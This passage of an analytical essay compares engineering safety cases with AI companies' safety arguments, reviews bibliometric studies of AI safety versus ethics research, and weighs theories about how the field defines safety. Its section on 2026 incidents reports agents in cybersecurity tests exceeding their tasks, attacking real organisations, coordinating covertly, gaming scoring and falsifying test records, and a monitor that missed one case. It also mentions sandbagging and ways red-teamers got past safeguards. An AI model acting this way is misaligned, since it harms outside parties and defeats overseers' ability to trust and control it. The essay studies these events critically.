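2. Find the hazards. A wrong translation could make a shopkeeper look like a fighter. Engineers enter each hazard in a log and record who has to deal with it.
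3. Reduce the risks and set requirements. The software must flag doubtful passages, for example, and may reverse the meaning of a message only very rarely.
4. Verify, or check that the software meets these requirements. Testers run it on thousands of messages whose correct translations they know, including messages full of slang and spelling mistakes.
5. Validate, or check that the software serves its purpose in real conditions without unacceptable risk. Analysts use it in an exercise, at night and under time pressure, and testers watch whether they notice the flags.
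6. Argue the case. The developer sets out what it claims, what evidence it has and why the evidence supports the claim. A named person, whom the British armed forces call the duty holder, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Verification and validation can give opposite results. Khlaaf and West mention an Israeli program that reportedly used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. A program like that could count every phone correctly and pass verification. It would still fail validation, because some phones are switched off and small children don't carry phones.

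Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below, and evidence such as a test report at the end of each branch. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation. They stress that a safety case should grow with the system, from first design to scrapping. Aircraft makers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but this test is one item in an argument that rests mainly on years of careful design decisions.

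Safety cases have their own weaknesses. Engineers use the phrase "paper safety" for a case written to justify a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### How AI companies argue that a model is safe

A company that develops a general-purpose model can't begin with one use, because its customers will find thousands. It begins with what the model might be able to do:

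1. Choose the dangerous capabilities to examine, usually those in the company's frontier safety framework.
2. Test the model for them. In a common cybersecurity test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data.
3. Probe the model for harmful outputs, which AI developers call red-teaming. Testers try to trick it into giving dangerous instructions, for instance by wrapping the request in a story.
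4. Add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or running a second program that blocks suspicious requests.
5. Argue that the remaining risk is low.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case along these lines. It covers a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its main argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below certain "red lines". The evidence includes the test results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release as users find better ways to prompt it. If the model improves more than forecast, the developer has to write a new case.

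The sketch also sets a numerical limit. The risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches 10⁻⁷ a year. By the arithmetic that applies to an emergency valve, a developer who wanted to support this claim from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would need about

3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

of operation without such an event. No developer can wait that long, so nearly everything depends on the argument that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and on the tests behind it.

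Those tests are fragile evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that agents could solve harder tasks when testers raised the usual cap on computing power. A model that fails under the cap may therefore succeed for a user who gives it more computing power. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Red-teaming can expose a safeguard's failures but can't rule out that an untried trick would work. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the safeguards were improving.

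### The charge of "safety revisionism"

In April 2025, Khlaaf and West gave the name "safety revisionism" to the replacement of established safety methods with ill-defined ones that have the same or similar names. They focus mainly on armed forces. A duty holder who sees "safety case" in a supplier's documents may assume the supplier has followed military standards, and may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

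Khlaaf and West complain that companies' safety cases do not state the system's use and setting, which engineers require. A promise that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures includes neither. They also object that Google DeepMind lists the safety case among its mitigations, as if it were one more safeguard. In engineering, the developer uses the safety case to bring together the analysis of hazards and the evidence that every safeguard works.

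The term "red-teaming" comes from security, where a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. Khlaaf and West think that AI developers use it to mean something closer to stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to discover unknown ways it can fail. But stress testers also need to be told what the system will be used for, because a tester who doesn't know that a model will translate intercepted messages has no reason to try misspelt Arabic.

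The most important part of Khlaaf and West's charge is that a high score on a general test, such as a set of puzzles, is weak evidence that a model can help to gather intelligence or select targets. In aviation, their point of comparison, a regulator certifies a particular design against particular requirements and does not certify vehicles in general. They cite reports that the Israeli army used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. They also criticise Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate these models. The task force relied on capability evaluations, and the department then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation.

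*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also supports the point about specific uses. It goes through the systems that armies use or may soon use, from facial recognition to logistics and drone swarms, and argues that criticisms of one type often do not apply to another. Favourable test results for one type presumably don't apply to another either. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, went further in an earlier article. It found very little evidence that military AI was fit for use, and favoured a moratorium until someone produced such evidence.

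Khlaaf and West's evidence is better on inadequate testing than on the effect of terminology. The armies in their cases tested too little, but it is unclear whether the term "safety case" misled any of the officers in charge.

They also think a safety framework should leave out some of the harms that AI companies test for. In their view, claims that a model might act on its own or resist control are speculative, rest on hypothetical scenarios and cannot be verified.

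### Replies and repairs

Six months before Khlaaf and West wrote their criticism, Buhl and colleagues had addressed part of it. They define a safety case almost exactly as engineers do, as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". They treat a system as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. They also require the developer to explain why staying below its capability thresholds would keep the risk acceptable, not just check that it followed its own framework.

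The disagreement is about what may count as a context. Buhl and colleagues accept a very brod one, in which many people use a model for whatever they like. This is reasonable for some dangers. To judge whether anybody could use a public model to make a weapon, the developer has to consider every user, because an attacker will choose the use that suits him. But such a broad context is nearly useless for judging the translation software, because a model that can't help a terrorist may still make a translation error that makes a shopkeeper look like a fighter.

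Supporters of safety cases for AI also admit that they can't yet produce good ones. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, write for UK AISI that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They don't know how to word the main claim, how to quantify their confidence, or how far test results apply outside the test. They hope to learn by writing rough sketches and templates. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but a company that gives such a sketch to an army should clearly label it as a sketch.

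Feakins and colleagues agree with much of the criticism and try to repair the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries, and this only makes sense if they also adopt the methods behind that record. Feakins and colleagues find several departures from those methods:

- The case often comes too late. Researchers test a finished model, find nothing alarming and argue that it is safe to release. An engineer would also ask what the developer did to make it safe during design and training.
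- Some claims have evidence but no argument. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an explanation of why those tests are enough.
- Researchers define hazards inconsistently. Giving a model the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, yet under some definitions it would count only if it might cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.
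- Some researchers suggest that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for weaker models. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because a powerful and poorly understood model needs a careful organisation around it.

They are more optimistic than Khlaaf and West about what AI companies already do. They see AI researchers' "threat models" as roughly equivalent to Guide 51's hazardous events, and the test results and safety reports that developers publish as the beginnings of a hazard log. The improvements they propose include keeping a proper log, deriving requirements from shared industry standards, naming who accepts each remaining risk, and updating the case until the developer retires the model.

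A worked example shows how this could look for biological and chemical weapons. The hazard exists partly because a model learns about dangerous subjects from its training text, which is too large for a developer to remove all the dangerous material. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on feedback can also make a model flatter its users, and a named person has to decide whether to accept that side effect. The finished diagram sorts the evidence by stage: development, deployment and the period afterwards.

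This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't fix everything. The diagram's main claim, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", includes neither a use for the system nor a probability. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny chance of it would make the risk infinite. They suggest that a developer could still use the ALARP principle to decide when to stop reducing the risk. But if the harm really were infinite, no safety measure could cost too much, so the developer would still need an agreed limit on the probability.

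*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds more fault with the engineering tradition, arguing that classical safety cases work poorly for AI models because developers update the models constantly and testers can't always mark their answers as right or wrong. It offers templates for these situations. A safety case for the translation software, for example, would have to specify which tests the army repeats whenever the supplier updates the model.

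Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI researchers should write safety cases. He fears that people who have to argue that a model is safe will start to believe it, a problem engineers call confirmation bias. He would rather have them collect evidence. Khlaaf and West reply that a good safety case includes "defeaters", which state reasons to doubt a claim and which the developer has to answer. Defeaters help most when somebody outside the company writes them.

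### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was not part of their task.

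The investigation for METR, an evaluation organisation, was independent but limited. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents were often unreliable.

Anthropic discovered four incidents of its own. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after its researchers replayed parts of the most serious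 incident with the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

In a separate case, UK AISI had deliberately given the same model internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

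These events weaken Khlaaf and West's claim that worries about models' own conduct are speculative. The models attacked real organisations without being told to. A safety engineer would now have to enter "the model exceeds its task" in the hazard log, with the dates it happened. The more extreme fears remain unconfirmed. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to escape oversight, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score.

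The break-ins also undermine the simplest kind of frontier safety case. In 2024, UK AISI wrote that existing models were not capable enough to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were sufficient evidence. For cyberattacks, at least, a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable, so it has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Anthropic argues that its safeguards work. The models in its tests ran without the safeguards used in its released products, and it found that one set of those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

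Ordinary safety engineering might have prevented some of the harm. An engineer who analysed the tests as carefully as they would analyse a product would have asked what happens if the network connection is open, if a task has no solution, or if nobody tells the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as planned. A safety case that covers only a model's release would have missed these dangers, which supports Feakins and colleagues' demand that the case begin during development. But isolation may become harder to guarantee. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

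The traditional methods also assume that a system, such as a valve, won't edit the records of its own tests. Some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to do so. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them apparently small trials. Anthropic had a related problem when it tested a program that reads a model's reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Engineers who adapt safety cases to AI will therefore need evidence that the test records themselves are reliable.

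Khlaaf and West's criticism of general tests has become stronger. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, which involved six runs. That is

6 ÷ 141,000 ≈ 1 in 23,500,

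although many of those runs may never have had internet access. When Anthropic rebuilt a situation like the one Mythos 5 had faced, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The same conduct can be very rare across all tests and common in one particular setting.

Anthropic has since added such a situation to its tests, but it expects other gaps remain and says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in use. An army that connects a model to its own networks, with its own orders and faulty equipment, is using it in a setting where the supplier has probably never tested it. The supplier's results can help the army decide which hazards to look for, but the army would still have to verify and validate the system in that setting.

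## What published AI safety research covers

AI safety researchers publish thousands of papers, but counting them by topic requires deciding which papers are about AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. Each team that has tried to count therefore had to choose a definition first, and these choices explain much of the disagreement between teams.

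### The growth of safety research

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences deal with machine learning, three with language processing and three with AI ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning.

The paper's definition of safety, drawn from company frameworks and the field's own research agendas, is narrow in the causes and systems it covers. It includes work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The paper classes work on making ordinary models dependable as reliability. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

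The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and by 2025 safety had overtaken them, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

The growth is much too large to be a labelling error, but the lead of 69 papers is not. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper. Since most papers pass that test, two models that were guessing would also agree fairly often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

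κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which is only moderate. One of the researchers examined 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this point and agreed with the main model on 29, so the labels are probably more accurate than the kappa suggests.

### Models rather than people

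The sharpest differences between safety and ethics papers are in their methods and evidence. One paper can appear in several rows of this table.

| What the paper does | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses automated metrics, such as scores on a set of test questions | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examines the inner workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designs attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
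| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mentions harm to people in its abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Evidence from systems in use is scarce in both fields, though much scarcer in safety. Some of this research is published in other disciplines, so a count of papers at computer science conferences leaves it out. The studies of the sepsis alert, for example, are medical research.

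An abstract counts toward the 11% if it mentions, even in one sentence, a harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Mentioning only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk is not enough, so a paper on stopping a model from helping to make a pathogen might not count, although an epidemic would harm many people. The 11% figure therefore measures how often safety abstracts say who gets hurt, not how many safety researchers want to prevent harm. The share varies by topic, from 2% of papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) to 46% of papers on auditing.

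None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race at all. This result follows partly from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which class work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add a test that does not depend on how papers were classified. Of all 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

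Some of the other papers cover side effects of safety measures. Several research teams found that filters for toxic language harm people who write in African American English, and published this as ethics research. A safety engineer would record this harm in the filter's own hazard log.

Ethics papers seldom name Black communities either. Only 77 do, or 1.8%. If safety papers did so at the same rate, there would be about

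2,182 × 77/4,226 ≈ 40

of them, so general rarity does not explain the zero. The true numbers may be a little higher, because the model missed abstracts that only imply a group, for instance by mentioning "dark-skinned patients".

### How little is about catastrophe

In public debate, AI safety often means preventing extinction. Silva and Oduro looked for research that fits this meaning and found 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety class. Fourteen are about models that scheme or deceive, eleven about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and one about biological risk. By contrast, 761 papers are about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming and 398 about training models to behave as their developers intend.

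The figure of 28 is too low as an estimate of all work on catastrophe, because each paper has only one main topic. A paper on tricking a model into explaining how to make a bomb would count as red-teaming. Research on supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors (113 papers), on the theory of intelligent agents (37) and on monitoring models (18) also owes much to worries about losing control. Adding these gives

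28 + 113 + 37 + 18 = 196 papers, or 9%.

The count shows what researchers study, but not necessarily why they study it. Someone who studies how a model stores facts may hope to catch a deceptive model one day without saying so in the abstract. The count is therefore a better guide to the field's results than to the risks that worry researchers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a different method in *AI Safety for Everyone* and also found little research on extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers up to November 2023 that combined AI terms with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works. After screening the 2,783 candidates and reading full texts, they kept 383.

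"AI Safety for Everyone", by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, sorts 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that learns from wrongly labelled examples or fails on distorted images. Other groups cover attacks, conditions that change after training, and agents that try dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the few papers on existential risk and theoretical work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction. The review reports that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a practical remedy.

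Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its public image and is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They are right that the research covers many causes of failure, but the link with safety engineering is less convincing. A safety engineer would want to know whether a classifier sorts X-rays or holiday photographs before calling its tolerance of wrong labels a gain in safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required each paper they reviewed to state a need for safe AI, but they excluded papers tied to one application, which removed much of the work that examines systems where people use them.

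Both counts support the criticism that conference research on AI safety is narrow, mainly in what it treats as the system and what evidence it uses. It tests models and rarely looks at the people who use them or are harmed by their mistakes. Catastrophe is a small part of this research, so the complaint that AI safety is obsessed with doomsday is less precise.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, although the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences were not yet available. They used a search for 216 keywords and a check by a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

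Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its total keyword matches. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they linked any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community.

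Their percentages for each community imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the two, so

(2.8 + 2.1) ÷ (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

This number means little without knowing what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against randomly shuffled labels and found it statistically significant, but they printed no chance figure for this measure. It is easy to estimate. About 55% of the ends of these links belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors. If the labels were random, the share of links joining two authors of the same kind would be

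0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 51%.

So the real comparison is between 83% and 51%, which is still a large gap.

Part of that gap comes from the method. Co-authors both receive their joint paper's score, which makes their labels more alike. An author whose papers match only safety keywords can't share a paper with one whose papers match only ethics keywords, because the joint paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link between the communities must therefore involve at least one author with a mixed record. Authors with mixed records make up 51% of the authors in the network, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned these authors to a side. A fairer test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together.

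Their other measures show a weaker separation. Within five steps through the network, a safety author can reach an ethics author in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when labels are random. Ethics authors can reach one another in only 15.0% of cases, slightly less often than safety authors can reach them. After seven steps, the difference between reaching one's own community and reaching the other is no longer statistically significant.

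Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. When the labels are assigned at random, the figure is 53%, so most of this dependence reflects the central position of prolific authors in a network of this kind.

Co-authorship is also only one form of contact. A safety researcher may read and use ethics papers for years without writing one.

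### Why the counts disagree

The three definitions of safety would treat the same paper differently, as the last row of this table shows.

| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 | Up to November 2023 |
| Safety means | Preventing misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable AI | Making advanced AI robust, reliable and faithful to its purpose | Work that uses words such as "safe" or "robust" and states a need for safe AI |
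| Basis for sorting | Titles and abstracts | Titles and abstracts | Full texts |
| A method that helps a classifier cope with blurred photographs | Reliability, so not safety | Safety | Safety |

Silva and Oduro measured how much this matters by comparing classifications for 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's data. The two teams largely agree on ethics, with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers also in Silva and Oduro's ethics class. Silva and Oduro classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. They put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and about 10% under ethics.

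Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad results and Silva and Oduro's narrow ones are compatible, because a team that counts robustness as safety will find much more everyday engineering than a team that excludes it. Neither definition is wrong, but quoting either result without its definition will mislead people. The results also cover different periods. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so the 2025 review ends just before the field's steepest growth.

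### Work that never reaches a conference

AI companies and research institutes publish much of their safety work on their own websites. If that work were mostly about catastrophe, or mostly about users, counts of conference papers would misrepresent the field.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) partly filled this gap. They added 1,397 papers from sources such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI to their earlier 383, and compared the total with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. The larger collection covers subjects such as safety cases, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and models that only pretend to accept their training. The most common remedies were still ways to make models withstand unusual inputs and attacks.

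Participatory methods, in which people affected by a system help to design or test it, are common in the ethics papers and "almost completely absent" from the safety papers. The ethics papers all come from conferences, so publishing at conferences does not by itself explain the safety papers' neglect of people. The comparison is limited because the safety papers come from laboratories as well as conferences, and because one person sorted all the papers using their titles and abstracts.

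The same study found that the wording of safety and ethics abstracts has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics ones. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

These studies left out blog posts, where much of the discussion about catastrophic risk takes place, and nobody outside a company can count its unpublished work. Conference counts can also miss reports like those METR and Anthropic released on their investigations of the 2026 break-ins, although these are too recent for any of the studies to have included. The 1.3% figure for work on catastrophe therefore covers only ten conferences, and the share across the whole field could be considerably higher.

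## Why groups adopt narrow or broad definitions

A count of papers shows what researchers study, but not why one group thinks of catastrophe when it hears "AI safety" and another thinks of biased hiring tools. Each group has theories about why the other uses its definition, and many of these are accusations. A theory is more believable if the supposed cause came before the definition, if the definition changed when the cause did, and if rival theories would have predicted something else.

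### Beliefs about the future

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Its members commonly rank problems by their scale, by how neglected they are and by how much difference extra effort would make. When they apply this method to AI, the result depends heavily on one estimate. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people expects

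0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million deaths,

and will put nearly every other problem with AI second. Someone who uses the same method but puts the chance at one in a million expects 8,000 deaths, and may decide that faulty medical software matters more. Dates matter too, because a danger five years away is more urgent than one a century away. Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, count the loss of future generations as well.

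People who put catastrophe first often say they do so because they consider it the more serious threat. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, offered prizes for arguments that might change its views on when very powerful AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. Schukraft (2023), who announced the winners, wrote that the foundation's worldview informs its grants on AI.

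AI safety experts disagree more than this suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, which is the belief outsiders most associate with the field. But more of the experts than the interviewers had expected disagreed with this and other standard views.

There is therefore good evidence that many individual researchers and at least one important funder define safety as they do because of their beliefs. It is harder to know where those beliefs came from, since people may join a field because they fear a catastrophe or come to fear one after joining.

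### Community and money

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the field sustains its ideas. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads a book about superintelligence, follows online forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that community members have posted on the same forums.

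Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold this community together:

- Web forums and career advice bring in new members and direct them to particular jobs.
- Forecasting gives members shared estimates of when powerful AI will arrive.
- Research papers turn their worries into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community considers important.

These activities could easily reinforce a definition, because a student who learns what AI safety is from a forum may later advise other students or judge a prize. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped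 some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The study is good evidence of how a community passes on a definition, but weaker evidence that the community causes people to hold one, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in the same depth. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, teachers and reading lists, so a comparison might have shown that every research field works in much the same way.

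The sudden loss of a large funder offers a better test. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterwards, and the number of safety papers at major conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. The field did not depend on this one donor, but the test is imperfect because other donors remained and the release of ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy drew enormous attention to AI.

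*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares grants with research output and finds that the two rarely arrive together. Interpretability received only about $1 million in grants but attracted some 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. In AI governance, by contrast, the money ran ahead of the publications. If donors simply bought the field's agenda, the best-funded subjects should have produced the most research. (A count of grants is likely to miss the salaries that AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers, so the real mismatch may be much smaller.)

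Donors may still have influenced which methods researchers use. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* reports that philanthropy in this area is unusually focused on technical problems, such as explaining the decisions of opaque models, rather than social ones. But since about 2023, governments have spent more on the field than philanthropists have, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. An explanation based on a few rich donors therefore fits the field's early years better than its recent ones.

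### Gebru and Torres on the field's roots

The most controversial explanation concerns where the community's ideas came from. Gebru and Torres (2024) argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that much of the drive to build AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which hopes to enhance human beings with technology.

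The argument combines three claims. The first is that these movements descend from eugenics. The second is that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. The third is that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for the harm their systems do to marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro extend the argument to definitions, and hold that AI safety leaves out racism because of the field's roots.

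Defenders of the movements reply that the acronym lumps together groups with conflicting beliefs. McLean's interviews give this some support, at least for AI safety, since even 17 specialists in one field disagreed about the main threat.

Where an idea came from is also a poor guide to what the people who use it now believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers who study racial discrimination routinely use. Anyone claiming that the old attitudes still determine today's definition would need evidence of them in present decisions, such as a funder's reasons for rejecting projects on bias.

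Silva and Oduro tested part of their view. They predicted in advance that safety papers would rely on tests of models and would not describe racial harm as a safety problem, and their counts matched. But a simple division of labour between two fields would produce the same counts, because researchers who study racism would then publish in ethics.

The claim that warnings of extinction help companies evade accountability is hard to reconcile with the fact that many people who give those warnings want companies to stop or slow down. The claim does fit a company that talks about future dangers while neglecting the harm its current products do, but in that case it is a claim about commercial interest and doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

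### What is easy to measure

A researcher can run a model on a thousand test questions in an afternoon, but studying the same model in a hospital requires permission, patients, access to records and perhaps a year. Researchers who must publish regularly therefore have a reason to prefer definitions of safety under which the test questions are enough. Silva and Oduro add that company frameworks influence which tests people build, and that these tests influence which research can get funded and published. A narrow definition could persist this way even if nobody still believed in the original reasons for it.

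Convenience may explain why safety papers rely heavily on automated metrics and study models instead of the people who use them, but it does not explain why they focus more on weapons than on hiring bias. Testing a language model for bias is about as easy as testing whether it refuses to explain bomb-making. A researcher can submit two identical job applications under different names and compare the scores. Most ethics papers also use automated metrics. Catastrophes are among the hardest things to measure, because they may lie in the future and researchers get little feedback on whether their work helps.

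Researchers have not yet shown that convenience causes the pattern. A good way to test this would be to give safety researchers easy access to patients or users and check whether the topics they study change. UK AISI's situation is close to this test. It has the staff and money for large experiments with people, and it has studied how chatbots persuade and whether they misinform voters.

### Commercial and professional interests

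Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have an interest in how safety is defined because they develop and sell the systems the definition applies to. A company that says the danger lies in future models can present itself as responsible without changing the product it sells today. Some corporate decisions fit this account. Albergotti mentions that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team, though this can be read either as a demotion of ethics or as an attempt to bring ethics work closer to the products.

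Other evidence counts against the theory. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that defined safety almost entirely by mass casualties and very large financial damage. If narrow definitions protect companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, but they opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies seem to object to binding rules whatever harms the rules cover. NVIDIA and Cohere don't fit the theory either, because they voluntarily include discrimination in their frameworks. Perhaps they expect business customers to worry about lawsuits, but that is a guess.

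A company can also profit from a broad and vague definition, by advertising every improvement as progress on safety. Commercial interest therefore predicts narrow and broad definitions about equally well. It explains a particular company's choice only when someone can predict which definition the company will prefer, or can produce internal documents that show why it chose one.

Accusations about professional territory are even harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias scorned extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist who often criticises content moderation, said the confusion benefited people who care about diversity and are good at navigating bureaucracies. Khlaaf and West want to reconnect AI safety with the engineering discipline the word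 came from, which would give safety engineers more authority over it.

Each of these people has a stake in the outcome, though Yudkowsky at least called his theory a guess. Definitions tend to match professions, but training would produce the same match without any scheming, since an engineer who has spent 20 years calculating failure rates will naturally think of safety in those terms. Safety engineers also disagree among themselves. Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer, readily discusses discrimination and threats to democracy as part of AI safety.

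### How two safety institutes changed their names

Governments provide the clearest evidence about causes, because they change their definitions on a known date and publish documents before and after.

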